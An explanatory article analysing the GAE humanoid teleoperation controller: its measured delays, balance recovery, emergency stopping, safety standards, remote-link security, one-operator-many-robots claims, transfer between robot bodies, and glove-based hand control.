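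Video adds a delay in the other direction, from the robot to the operator. To grasp a bottle in another city, the operator needs to see it, and each camera image takes time to record, compress, transmit, decompress and display. GAE's anticipation applies only to the motion data going to the robot. If the video takes 150 milliseconds, the operator sees the robot's hand where it was 150 milliseconds ago, even if that hand is moving exactly in time with their own.

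An older system, described in *Prescient teleoperation of humanoid robots* (2021), compensated for delay in both directions. The experiments used a humanoid called iCub and a round-trip delay of about 1.5 seconds, split equally between the two directions. A robot has to move ahead of the operator by the length of the video delay for the returning picture to match the operator's present movement. The system based its predictions on a collection of earlier whole-body movements. In a test on a 10-second movement, the average error was about 2.5 centimetres with a 1-second delay and more than 10 centimetres with a 3-second delay. The operator found the system hard to use when the delay exceeded 2 seconds.

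These delays are far longer than the 100 milliseconds for which GAE's accuracy is known. Wang and colleagues report neither the network delay nor the value of τ for the Beijing test, so it is unclear how close it came to that limit. Waving and stepping are repetitive and therefore easy to predict. Grasping the bottle is better evidence that the link was usable, although an operator can do it slowly. GAE is also not the only system to have been used over this route. IMPO's *RealMan Conducts Cross-Regional Teleoperation Humanoid Demonstration 1,200 Kilometers Apart* describes how a trainer in Beijing made humanoids at a conference in Hangzhou hand over a towel and pass fruit, but it does not give the delay either.

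### Measured delays and the phrase "in milliseconds"

Published delays are comparable only if they are measured between the same points. In *MIRROR* (2026), a system that copies a person seen by a camera, the average delay of 54.9 milliseconds runs from perception to the moment the robot receives its commands, before the motors respond. Cao and colleagues report a delay of about 20 milliseconds from headset data to the network's output in their own system, but 65 milliseconds from the operator's movement to the robot's.

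The longer figure comes from video. Cao and colleagues filmed the operator and the robot together at 200 frames per second, used software to compute the motion in each part of the picture, and compared when the two motions peaked. Xiong and colleagues developed a similar method and checked it against motion capture. For a movement with a true delay of 51 milliseconds, two cameras gave 55 and 60 milliseconds. Xiong's team also applied the method to videos released by other teams, but those values are rougher because it had no control over the filming.

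| System | Delay | Who obtained it, and how | Includes motor response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TWIST | about 900 ms | Ze and colleagues, rough estimate from video | yes |
| TWIST | over 700 ms | Xiong and colleagues, released video | yes |
| TWIST2 | under 100 ms | Ze and colleagues, inferred from the speed of the parts | not measured |
| TWIST2 | 234 ms | Xiong and colleagues, released video | yes |
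| TWIST2 | 120 ms | Cao and colleagues, own video | yes |
| SONIC | 427 ms | Xiong and colleagues, released video | yes |
| SONIC, ten future frames | 245 ms | Cao and colleagues, own video | yes |
| SONIC, four future frames | 145 ms | Cao and colleagues, own video | yes |
| ExtremControl | 54 ms (optical), 64 ms (VR) | Xiong and colleagues, own video | yes |
| HuMiT | 65 ms | Cao and colleagues, own video | yes |
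| MIRROR | 55 ms | its developers, timing of the processing chain | no |

The figures for the same system can differ by a factor of two. The lowest figure for TWIST2, below 100 milliseconds, is the least well supported, because Ze and colleagues infer it from the fact that every part of the system delivers more than 50 results per second. A high rate does not guarantee a short delay, just as a factory that finishes a car every minute may spend a day on each one. The measurements by Cao and colleagues are the most useful for comparing systems, because they used the same VR equipment and method for all four entries. However, one of the systems is their own, and its figure is based on only 16 pairs of peaks.

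GAE is missing from the table because Wang and colleagues publish no measured end-to-end delay for it, either in the laboratory or between the two cities. They write only that the horizon can be set from the equipment's measured delay. The best evidence is the side-by-side test, where a horizon of 80 milliseconds brought the robot's movements closer to the operator's. This suggests an uncompensated delay of at least several tens of milliseconds.

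A future measurement of the delay would need to report regular movements and sudden starts separately. Video methods work best with a hand that swings back and forth, which is also the easiest movement to predict. GAE might show almost no lag on that movement and still start 80 milliseconds late on an unexpected punch.

The launch reports' phrase "in milliseconds" is not credible as a response time for the GAE described in September if it means fewer than ten. The wait between a new measurement and the next control step alone averages 10 milliseconds, and the fastest comparable systems need 54 to 65 milliseconds in total. "Real time" is just as loose a label. *Learning Human-to-Humanoid Real-Time Whole-Body Teleoperation* uses it for a system whose delay Xiong and colleagues put at about 373 milliseconds. "Within about a tenth of a second" would describe GAE more informatively, but that is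 an estimate for the September version, and it is unknown whether the robot in the March demonstration already used anticipation.

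## Balance, lost signals and obstacles

Anticipation brings the robot's posture closer to the operator's, but a matching posture does not keep the robot upright. A person balances by constantly shifting pressure between heel and toes and from one foot to the other. The suit records the operator's movements but not how hard each foot presses on the floor. Copying that pressure would not help either, because it corrects the sway of the operator's body on the operator's floor. The robot's weight is distributed differently, and it may stand on a more slippery surface or be pushed when the operator is not.

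### When a robot has to take a step

A motionless robot stays up as long as its centre of mass, the average position of all its weight, is above its feet or the space between them. Once the robot moves, speed matters as well. Engineers often simplify the robot to a single mass at a constant height h. The floor's upward push acts as if it came from one point under the feet, the centre of pressure, and the mass accelerates according to:

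acceleration = (g / h) × (position of the mass − position of the centre of pressure)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². When the robot's centre of mass is in front of its centre of pressure, the centre of mass accelerates forwards. To brake, the robot has to move the centre of pressure ahead of the centre of mass, but the centre of pressure can't go past the robot's toes.

The capture point combines position and speed in one number:

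capture point = position of the mass + speed / √(g / h)

If the robot puts its centre of pressure exactly at the capture point, its centre of mass comes to rest above that point. The idea dates from a 2006 conference paper by Pratt, Carff and colleagues on how humanoids recover from pushes.

If a robot's centre of mass is 0.7 metres high, the square root is 3.74 per second, and a push that adds 0.4 metres per second moves the capture point forwards by 0.4 / 3.74 = 0.107 metres, or about 11 centimetres. If the robot's feet are 20 centimetres long and its mass was above their middle, the toes are 10 centimetres ahead. Even with all its weight on its toes, the robot can't stop, because the capture point starts just under a centimetre beyond them and the gap grows to about 4 centimetres after half a second and nearly 30 after one second. This simple model leaves out swinging the arms and bending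 the trunk, which can make up for a very small gap. Otherwise the robot has to step.

Nobody pushed the operator, so the recorded movement contains no recovery step. The controller has to depart from its target to add one. GAE learned to do this from random disturbances in training, where a fall loses far more reward than a short departure. The robot also has less time to recover than a person would, because its centre of mass is lower. If the operator's is 1 metre high, the same imbalance grows about a fifth faster in the robot.

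### Three demonstrations

Wang and colleagues show GAE coping with a lost signal, a blow and an extra load.

In the first demonstration, the motion stream froze in the middle of a kick, as it might when a network fails or the suit disconnects. The robot kept receiving the last posture, with one leg in the air. A person may be able to pass through this posture but not hold it, because a kicker's centre of mass can be well outside the standing foot during the movement. GAE's input also includes speeds, so unless the software sets them to zero, the frozen frame describes a foot that stays in one place while moving forwards at several metres per second. GAE brought the robot into a balanced posture close to the frozen one, and the robot stayed up.

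This behaviour is useful, but it covers only part of what happens when a connection fails. If the stream freezes during a run, the robot has much more speed to lose. The operator may also be in a completely different posture when the signal returns, which makes the target posture jump from one frame to the next. Software could blend the two postures over a second or so, but Wang and colleagues do not describe how the robot resumes.

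In a comparable test, described in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) interrupted the radio link to a Unitree G1 that was moving small cubes in a factory cell. They switched off the access point, disconnected an antenna, unplugged a cable and stopped the controlling computer, three times each. In all 12 trials the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. It was not kicking, and it was using its built-in walking controller, which does not copy a person.

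In the second GAE demonstration, someone struck the robot hard on the pelvis. It staggered forwards for several steps and then recovered. The staggering suggests that either the first step did not reach the capture point or the robot landed with too much speed left, and that the controller kept correcting. The recovery fits the company's statement in March that Titan o1 had corrected itself after losing its balance.

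In the third demonstration, the robot carried a load of about 5 kilograms and still moved smoothly. If a 35-kilogram robot carries 5 kilograms at a point 30 centimetres in front of its centre of mass, the combined centre of mass moves forwards by 5 × 30 / 40 = 3.75 centimetres. That is more than a third of the 10 centimetres to the toes in the earlier example. A load close to the trunk is much easier to carry, but Wang and colleagues do not state where they attached it.

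They also don't state the force of the blow, how many attempts and falls there were, or which robot was used in these trials. The demonstrations show that GAE can recover in these situations, but not how often it fails.

Work on SONIC, a rival system, suggests where falls are most likely. In *Athena-WBC*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran SONIC on movements from its own training collection. Its failures clustered in rapid changes of direction, abrupt changes of foot contact, poses with little support and slow recoveries of balance. In the team's own experiments, controllers still failed some movements even when they trained on nothing else.

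Jiang and colleagues blame the training method for part of this. Penalties for effort and abrupt commands make a robot move smoothly, but they also discourage the violent correction that a fast turn may need. In poses with little support, a robot that has just begun training falls before it can learn anything, so the team started training under reduced gravity and gradually restored normal gravity. GAE's reward contains similar penalties, but nobody has published a breakdown of its failures, so it is unknown whether GAE has the same weakness.

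### Stairs the controller cannot detect

GAE receives no camera images or laser measurements. Its developers call this the system's main limitation and write that it restricts the robot's use on stairs and among obstacles. The robot detects a step only when its foot hits it, so the operator has to keep it away from steps.

A video feed does not fully solve this for the operator. A person on a flat floor can lift their feet high enough to imitate climbing, but their pelvis does not rise with each step as it would on real stairs. A robot copying these movements would therefore raise its feet but keep its body at the same height. It may also lift its feet too low for the stair. If the robot is 74 per cent of the operator's height, it raises its foot only about 15 centimetres when the operator lifts theirs by 20.

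*PGMT* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), published in September, the same month as the GAE paper, describes a controller that adapts the movement to the ground. Software turns measurements from a laser scanner on a G1 into a map of ground heights, with 21 × 21 points covering an area of 2 × 2 metres. A small network uses the robot's recent motion and the movement it is about to make to pick four places on the map, such as a likely foothold or the edge of a step. The controller then combines the heights around these places with the target movement.

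Training takes place in two stages. The controller first learns to follow movements on flat ground and to get up after a fall. It then practises on slopes, stairs, boxes and rough ground. Since the movements come from recordings on flat floors, strict copying would drive the feet into the stairs. Li and colleagues therefore forgive part of the error in the lower body:

counted error = actual error − allowance (or zero, if the allowance is larger)

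If the allowance is 8 centimetres and a foot lands 10 centimetres from its target, the robot loses reward for only 2 centimetres of the error. The allowance grows with the difficulty of the terrain but does not apply to the upper body. The robot can therefore change its footing on a staircase but still has to wave as the target does.

In simulation, each controller made 9,600 attempts to keep going for 30 seconds on five kinds of ground:

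| Controller | Completed, all levels | Completed, hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| SONIC, no terrain training | 25.1% | 20.7% |
| PGMT after flat-ground training only | 40.0% | 35.3% |
| PGMT with terrain training, no height data | 86.5% | 78.9% |
| PGMT with terrain training and height data | 87.8% | 83.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from practising on uneven ground. The height map adds only about one percentage point overall and four points at the hardest level. It matters most on the hardest stairs, where the full controller completed 78 per cent of attempts, compared with 65 to 70 per cent for the versions with less or no terrain information.

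This is encouraging for GAE because it suggests that terrain training could make the robot much steadier without added sensors. Wang and colleagues do not mention uneven ground among the conditions they vary in training. However, a controller without a map can detect the ground only on contact, and a stumble that is harmless in simulation may damage a real robot.

Using PGMT, a real G1 climbed stairs and boxes up to 37 centimetres high, equivalent to a 50-centimetre box for a person 1.75 metres tall. Li and colleagues do not say how many attempts they made. They also demonstrated teleoperation, in which a person in VR equipment made the robot punch, squat and lie down. But on the stairs, the operator directly controlled only the upper body. A program generated the leg movements from simple walking commands, so the robot was not copying a person climbing stairs.

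A height map also records only shapes, so it does not distinguish a box that the robot should step over from one that the operator wants it to kick.

### An emergency stop that needs power

A two-legged robot falls when it loses power, whereas most industrial machines become safe. A robot arm on a bench, for example, brakes and stays where it is, so its emergency stop can simply cut the supply. If a 35-kilogram two-legged robot falls and its centre of mass drops by 70 centimetres, the fall releases about 240 joules, as much as a 5-kilogram weight dropped from almost 5 metres.

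Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this the fail-passive gap. Industrial standards define a category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, and a category 1 stop, which keeps the power on until the machine has halted. A humanoid needs something closer to category 1, but it has to keep balancing even after it halts, which requires power and working sensors and controller. It could switch off safely only after sitting or lying down.

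Stopping can also make the robot fall. With both feet on the ground, it can slow down quickly. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot first has to put that foot down near its capture point, and braking too hard can tip it over. In the Siemens cell, the G1 took between 0.3 and 1 second to stop. Including detection and transmission, the worst case was about 1.1 seconds.

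That time, 1.1 seconds, determines how far away people have to stay. The usual formula for placing a light curtain, a row of light beams that triggers a stop when broken, assumes a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. A person would therefore cover 1.6 × 1.1 = 1.76 metres before the stop, more than the shorter side of the 3 by 1.5 metre cell. The formula also adds a margin for the curtain's resolution, and a robot walking towards the person needs still more space.

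No reliability figure exists for the robot's part of this chain, where a neural network keeps the robot standing. The G1's onboard computer is also not certified for safety functions. In a conventional Siemens system that Ding and colleagues use for comparison, the whole emergency stop has a probability of dangerous failure of about 7 in a billion per hour. Engineers can calculate this because the system cuts the power with two switches, and they know how often such switches fail.

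Some researchers train a separate network for emergencies. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fallback controller that brings the robot to a stable stance on both feet, and a monitor that estimates whether this is still possible. A similar system in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) tries to stop upright only if two separate estimates have both been favourable for five control steps in a row. Otherwise the motors only resist movement, and the robot sinks to the ground.

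In simulation, their stopping controller succeeded from 96.4 per cent of nearly 180,000 starting positions. It worked well at speeds below 2 metres per second, and its limit was somewhere between 2 and 3. In another simulated test, the monitor wrongly approved 31 of 797 stops that ended in a fall. Because it was cautious, it also rejected about one in ten stops that would have succeeded.

The team then triggered stops on a real G1 near the riskiest moment of five movements, 30 times each. In the three easiest movements, 3, 1 and 1 of the stops failed, compared with 28 in the hardest. For the remaining movement, the paper gives conflicting failure rates of 1 in 30 and 50 per cent. These results are worrying for a robot that kicks and fights, because it may not be able to stop safely during its most impressive movements.

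GAE's response to a frozen signal resembles a controlled stop, but it depends on the same network and computer that may have caused the emergency. Wang and colleagues describe no separate stopping system. The simplest protection for spectators is distance. A 1.3-metre-tall robot that falls over reaches about 1.3 metres from where it stood, and further if it staggers first.

### Safety standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced. It had reached the committee-draft stage by mid-2026. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), published by Novanta, a component maker that belongs to the working group, dates the start of the work to July 2025 and describes a three-year schedule, which would put publication around mid-2028.

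The standard may not apply to Titan o1. The draft excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are controlled solely by an operator, such as by remote control. A robot that walks only where its operator walks seems to fit that description. The draft also excludes places open to the public, such as the venue of a robot fight. The standard could apply if the company adds autonomous walking and sells the robot to factories.

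For robots outside industry, the draft refers to other standards such as ISO 13482, which covers service robots. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a trade-magazine guide, the new edition of ISO 13482 was in final approval in September but not yet published. Manufacturers in Europe have little time to wait for it because, according to the French workplace-safety institute INRS, the EU's new Machinery Regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027 without a transition period.

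China is moving faster, although much of its work concerns performance and compatibility. At the end of February 2026, a national committee published a framework for humanoid standards, the country's first to cover the whole industry, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that in August the industry ministry proposed at least 100 key standards by 2028, including some on safety governance.

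The first six national standards under this effort take effect on 1 April 2027. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists their subjects as general rules, perception, planning, motion control, task operation and simulation testing. The perception standard, at least, is voluntary. A separate draft on general technical requirements for robot teleoperation was open for public comment in October. It is the Chinese text most directly relevant to Titan o1, but its requirements are not yet final.

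### Security of the remote link

A remotely operated robot also has to reject commands from strangers. GAE's input describes a movement but doesn't identify the sender, so the network will copy an intruder as readily as its operator. Other software has to verify the sender and discard altered or outdated data before they reach the controller. An attacker who blocks the signal can still interrupt a movement at a bad moment, so the robot's response to a frozen stream affects security as well as reliability.

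Research on Unitree's G1, the robot used in most of GAE's hardware trials, shows that these protections cannot be assumed. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) reports both sophisticated safeguards and critical weaknesses. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) found that the robot regularly sent sensor and status data to outside servers without notifying its operator. This matters because a humanoid may carry cameras and microphones through a home or factory.

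In August 2026, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported two further flaws in the G1 EDU, the version for researchers and developers. Either flaw could give an attacker full control of the robot's computer, one over a short-range wireless connection, and it was unclear which software versions had fixed them. The attacker could then bypass GAE, so protecting only the link to the operator would not be enough.

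Researchers have paid less attention to these risks than to collisions and falls. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety. The findings on the G1 may not apply to Titan o1, which has its own hardware and may run different software. No one has published a comparable security assessment of Titan o1, and Wang and colleagues do not describe how they protected the connection between Beijing and Hangzhou.

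## One operator, several robots, different bodies

GAE's input describes a moving human body and contains nothing about the robot that will copy it. Software can therefore duplicate the operator's motion stream and send it to several robots at once. The stream is small. SMPL, the digital body that GAE uses, has 24 joints. If each needs 12 numbers for position, velocity and rotation, at four bytes per number and 50 frames per second, the data rate is:

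24 × 12 × 4 × 50 = 57,600 bytes per second

That is about 0.46 megabits per second. Thirty-six robots would need less than 17 megabits per second, which an ordinary office network can carry.

One operator can control additional robots, but each needs another computer to run its own copy of the executor. The copies must be separate because the network combines the shared human motion with each robot's joint angles, tilt and speed of rotation. The same kick therefore produces different motor commands in each robot, and if someone pushes one robot, only that robot takes a recovery step. Each copy can also have its own settings, as in the delay test, where two G1s followed one operator with different anticipation horizons.

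The robots copy the same movement, but GAE's input does not correct drift in their positions on the floor. If two robots walk 5 metres side by side and each veers 3 degrees towards the other, they end up 52 centimetres closer together. That is enough for their arms to collide if they started a metre apart. A group that walks far needs a way to restore its formation, and Wang and colleagues do not describe one.

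### From three robots to "dozens"

The company has never published a precise limit on how many robots one person can control. In March, Xinhua reported one person controlling "multiple robots", while CnTechPost reported "dozens of devices". In August, Gasgoo's *Westlake University's First Robotics Commercialization, Secures 500 Million Yuan in Six Months* described "one-to-many" control of a swarm from a single motion-capture device but did not give the swarm's size.

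Wang and colleagues demonstrated the largest documented group running GAE, in which three humanoids followed the same operator at the same time: a Unitree G1, a Westlake o1 and a PM01 from the Chinese company EngineAI. They report that all three followed effectively despite their different bodies, but they don't give error measurements, the duration or the number of attempts. The robot fight does not add to this evidence, because each of the two robots had its own operator.

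*Video shows humanoid robots mirroring lead dancer's moves in China* (Mishra, 2026) describes a larger group, six G1s that mirrored a performer in motion-capture equipment in Shanghai in June 2026. Nothing connects them with Westlake Robotics. The report is a few lines long, relies on a post on X and does not name the controller. It also mentions a record attempt that involved tracking 100 people simultaneously.

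Nothing in GAE's design rules out dozens of robots, so the company's claim is plausible, but no published demonstration comes close to that number. A video of many robots moving in unison would not by itself prove that the operator was controlling them live. As Robohub's *Robot choreographies* (2013) explains, developers usually program a group dance in advance and start all the robots with one wireless signal. A convincing demonstration would need the operator to do something unplanned, such as repeating a gesture chosen by someone in the audience.

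### Many bodies, one task

Controlling dozens of robots sounds like doing the work of dozens of people. Research on human-robot interaction offers a way to test this. Its term for the number of robots that one person can manage is fan-out, which Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, calculate as:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

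Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to bring it back to full performance. If a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to three others in the meantime, so the fan-out is 60 / 20 + 1 = 4.

A robot that copies its operator continuously has almost no neglect time. When the operator stops reaching for a box, the robot stops too. If the signal freezes, GAE can keep the robot upright, but the robot makes no progress with its task. With a neglect time of zero, the formula gives a fan-out of one.

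Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, reach the same result from the share of the operator's time that one robot takes up, which approaches 100 per cent for teleoperated robots. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, divide the time a machine works after an instruction by the interaction time. They compare teleoperation to driving. A car makes progress only while someone steers it, so the two times are nearly equal and a person cannot drive two cars at once.

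The three-robot demonstration does not contradict this, because the formula applies to independent robots, which don't affect each other's performance and can't do each other's jobs. Three robots that copy one wave are all doing the same task. The operator controls more robots, but can't make one open a door while another carries a box.

One operator may be able to supervise several robots if they work mostly by themselves. In *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone inspection, each drone needed attention about once every 263 seconds. A manual takeover took about 38 seconds, including 5 seconds for the pilot to grasp the situation. If every interaction took that long, Olsen and Wood's formula would give 263 / 38, or about seven drones per pilot. The researchers tested fleets of 5, 10 and 15.

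*Reverse to Advance* (2026) makes a similar estimate for robots that learn handling tasks and occasionally need help. In the least demanding task, one robot needed 21 seconds of human intervention in 2,472 seconds of operation. Ten such robots would take up:

10 × 21 / 2,472 = 8.5 per cent of one operator's time

The figure is 30.8 per cent for the most demanding of the four tasks. These figures are calculated from tests of a single robot and do not account for several robots needing help at once. Still, the saving in labour comes from the robots' autonomy, because continuous copying takes all of the operator's time even with one robot.

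*GHOST in the Robots* (2026) reviews several ways for one person to carry out more than one task, including an earlier system that assigned one of the operator's arms to each of two robots. Whole-body copying rules this out because it uses both arms to control one robot. According to the paper, no earlier system gave one person both a live three-dimensional view of the shared workspace and independent, direct control of several mobile robots with arms.

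When humanoids have to do different things together, researchers still tend to use one operator per robot. *Duet* (2026) uses two operators for two different robots, a G1 and a Vega1, and each operator receives video from their own robot. *CoHuB* (2026) also uses one operator per robot, in simulation, so that the operators can react to each other as the robots work together.

### Where identical movement works

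Identical movement suits performances because spectators want the robots to match, a hand that is 3 centimetres out of place hardly shows, and the robots do not have to handle anything. Live control also lets the performer improvise, unlike stored choreography.

Handling objects is much harder, because the objects are rarely in exactly the same place. Suppose twelve robots each have to grasp a bottle 7 centimetres wide with a hand that opens to 10 centimetres, which leaves 1.5 centimetres on either side. The operator watches one robot and guides its hand to the bottle. The other eleven bottles are slightly out of place to the left or right, and their offsets follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. Each of the other robots then has a 55 per cent chance of fitting its fingers around its bottle. On average six of the eleven succeed, and all eleven succeed only about once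 in 770 attempts.

Placing the bottles more precisely would not be enough, because each robot's hand would still miss differently. GAE's average position error was 3.3 centimetres even for easy movements in simulation. An operator with one robot can see the error and move their own hand to correct it. An operator with twelve robots cannot correct one without also moving the other eleven.

Different bodies make the problem worse. If one robot's hand moves 45 centimetres forwards, the hand of a robot that is 5 per cent taller but has the same proportions moves about 47. That difference alone exceeds the 1.5 centimetres of clearance in the example.

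If a factory fixed every object in exactly the same position relative to each robot, a recorded movement might replace the live operator. Continuous one-to-many copying is most useful when the movement has to be improvised but can be the same for every robot, and few practical jobs meet both conditions.

### The chance that every robot succeeds

A larger group also has more opportunities to fail. In simulation, GAE completed 93.9 per cent of the hard test movements. If twelve robots each had that chance of completing a movement, independently of one another, the chance that all of them would do so is:

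0.939¹² = 0.47

So at least one robot would fail in about half of all performances. The same calculation for other groups gives:

| Number of robots | All complete an easy movement | All complete a hard movement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 94% |
| 3 | 92% | 83% |
| 12 | 72% | 47% |
| 36 | 37% | 10% |

For all twelve to succeed nine times out of ten, each would need a success rate of 99.1 per cent.

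These figures are only an illustration. A failure in GAE's test is not always a fall, and real robots may do better or worse than simulated ones.

The robots are also unlikely to fail independently, because they all receive the same movement. At the other extreme, if GAE always completed the same 93.9 per cent of hard movements and always failed at the rest, twelve identical robots would all succeed together on the 93.9 per cent and all fail together on the other 6.1 per cent. The real pattern is probably somewhere in between. A performer can reduce failures by rehearsing and leaving out the movements that cause trouble, but unrehearsed movements still carry the full risk.

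A fall is also harder to recover from when several robots copy one operator. To get the fallen robot back on its feet by copying, the operator has to lie down and stand up again, and the robots still standing would lie down too unless software first disconnected them from the stream.

### Does one model fit every body?

The three robots in the demonstration had different bodies. Westlake Robotics told Xinhua that GAE can be deployed on robots of different structures and sizes. According to Gasgoo's August report, GAE is compatible with most humanoids on the market, and other manufacturers can license it. Wang Donglin has described the model's output as general trajectories rather than joint angles for a particular machine.

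The September paper describes something more limited. GAE's network outputs one target angle per joint, so its output has to match a particular robot's joints. To adapt it to the Westlake o1, the developers used "embodiment-specific fine-tuning", which means training an existing network further for the new body. They do not report how much data or computing time this took, or how they adapted GAE to the PM01.

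Joint targets do not carry over from one robot to another even when the joints match, because the offset that lets a bent knee carry the robot depends on the robot's weight and size. Suppose a 35-kilogram robot, 1.32 metres tall, needs 20 newton metres at the knee to hold a crouch. With P = 100 newton metres per radian, the target has to be 0.2 radian, or 11 degrees, away from the actual angle. In the same crouch, a robot with the same proportions that weighs 55 kilograms and is 1.65 metres tall needs about twice the torque:

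20 × (55 / 35) × (1.65 / 1.32) = 39 newton metres

With the same P, the difference between the target and actual angles must reach 22 degrees. If the larger robot received the smaller one's commands, its knees would sag.

The simplest explanation for the mismatch between the paper and the company's statements is that the company uses the name GAE for a training method and a pretrained network, from which its developers make a separate controller for each robot. Wang and colleagues write that the GAE "framework" transfers between bodies. Alternatively, the March version of GAE may have worked differently, for example by producing a general movement that a separate controller converted for each robot. Wang may also have meant the trajectories from the generator policy, although these are also specific to one robot body and include its joint angles.

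On this reading, the robots in the demonstration shared a motion stream and a training method, but probably not an identical network. The claim that GAE can run on many bodies is then reasonable, as long as customers expect a period of adaptation for a new robot. The evidence does not support installing the G1's controller on any other humanoid and expecting it to copy a person's movements immediately.

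### How much adaptation a new body needs

In *Any2Any*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese robot maker LimX Dynamics transferred existing controllers between four humanoids with 19 to 31 joints. One of those controllers was SONIC, GAE's rival, which Nvidia had trained for the G1.

Their method first translates between the two robots' joints, which requires no training. Software puts the new robot's measurements into the order that the old network expects, fills in zeros for joints that the new robot lacks and drops those that the old robot lacked. LimX's Oli, for example, has 31 joints, two of them in the head, where the 29-joint G1 has none. The translation also accounts for differences in geometry:

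joint values for the old network = J × D⁻¹ × S × joint values of the new robot

S is a table of zeros and ones that matches the joints. D corrects for the angle of the hip axes, which are tilted by 25 degrees in Oli but not in the G1. A 20-degree turn of Oli's hip motor about its tilted axis corresponds to roughly 18 degrees of forward swing and 8 degrees at a neighbouring hip joint. J accounts for ankles and waists in which linked motors move a joint together. The network's commands go through the reverse translation before they reach the motors.

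Translation does not account for weight, motor strength or contact with the ground, so the second step is training. Yang and colleagues leave the old network's parameters unchanged and add a small correction to some of its layers, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA):

new layer = old layer + B × A

A layer is a table of numbers, and B and A are two much smaller tables whose product is the same size as the layer. A layer with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns contains about 1.05 million numbers. If B is 16 columns wide and A is 16 rows high, the correction needs only 2 × 16 × 1,024 = 32,768 numbers, or about 3 per cent as many. In one of the team's transfers, 5.3 per cent of the whole network was trainable.

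The correction worked best in the parts that process the robot's own state and produce its commands. The part that reads the target movement could stay unchanged. This makes sense because a different robot needs different forces to perform the same kick.

Adapting SONIC to Oli took 90 GPU-hours, about 1 per cent of the roughly 9,000 that Nvidia had used to train it. Yang and colleagues compared the adapted controller with one trained from scratch for Oli using the same amount of computing time. On fast movements that neither had trained on, the adapted controller succeeded in 90.6 per cent of cases and the new one in 83.1 per cent. The average joint position error was 4.7 centimetres for the adapted controller and 7.0 for the new one. The adapted controller also made a real Oli walk, run, turn and dance, though the team does not report the number of attempts.

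The comparison favours adaptation to some extent, because 90 GPU-hours is very little compute for training from scratch. It does not show whether the adapted controller would match one given SONIC's full training on Oli. Yang and colleagues also removed crawling and other movements near the ground from the fast test set, so the success rate on that set cannot be compared directly with GAE's on its own hard set.

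When the team retrained a whole network for a new robot without first matching its joints to the old robot's, the network learned more slowly and ended with a lower reward than it did with matched joints. Without matching, the numbers for one joint arrived in the place of another's, which limited the use of what the network had already learned.

GAE may be easier to transfer in one respect. Its target is a human movement, which has the same format for every robot, and a separate part of the network reads it. Developers would therefore mainly have to adapt the parts that handle the robot's own state and commands, which also mattered most in *Any2Any*. But GAE is much larger than the first version of SONIC, and its executor learns from trajectories made for a particular body, so developers may also have to adapt the generator and produce new trajectories. The 90 GPU-hours for SONIC show that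 moving a controller to a new humanoid can take little compute, but they are not an estimate for GAE.

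## Remote work, the data it yields and the step to autonomy

Most useful work depends on the hands, whichever body GAE controls. A robot can kick a ball without using its fingers, but it needs them to turn a key or plug in a cable.

### Gloves and robot hands

The operator of Titan o1 wears data gloves that measure how the fingers bend. Their maker, MANUS, says the gloves output 25 degrees of freedom and capture every finger even when the hand is holding something, which cameras often can't do. MANUS also says their accuracy stays stable over long sessions without recalibration, but its page about Titan o1 includes no error figures.

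Wang and colleagues used two kinds of robot hand, the three-fingered Dex3 from Unitree and the Revo2 from the Chinese company BrainCo. A three-fingered hand has no counterpart to the operator's ring and little fingers, so the developers have to choose which human fingers each robot finger follows.

GAE probably does not move the fingers. Its reward covers the body only as far as the wrists, and its input, the SMPL skeleton, has no finger joints. The glove data most likely reach the robot's hands through a separate program, which Wang and colleagues do not describe. But MANUS writes that GAE depends on the gloves' data. That may be loose wording, or the March version may have worked differently.

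The published tasks are grasping a bottle, handling a cardboard box and using tools. The first two were done over the link from Beijing to Hangzhou. The box task tests the hands least, because a robot can hold a box between its palms, while the bottle and the tools need fingers. Wang and colleagues describe the handling as stable, but they do not report how many attempts the operators made, how often the robot dropped something or how long each task took.

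They also describe no sense of touch for the operator, and neither does MANUS. This matters because of the way robot motors produce force. Suppose each finger follows the same formula as the robot's other joints, in which torque grows with the gap between the target angle and the actual angle. The bottle stops the robot's fingers, but the operator's hand is empty and can keep closing. The further it closes, the harder the robot squeezes:

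grip force = P × (target angle − actual angle) / length of the finger

If P is 1 newton metre per radian, the finger is 8 centimetres long and the operator closes 0.2 radian (11 degrees) past the point of contact, the force is 1 × 0.2 / 0.08 = 2.5 newtons. A full half-litre bottle weighs about 4.9 newtons. With a friction coefficient of 0.5 and a thumb pressing from the other side, the robot needs a grip of 4.9 newtons to hold the bottle, so it slips at 2.5. To hold it, the operator has to close about 22 degrees past contact, and the same movement might crush a paper cup.

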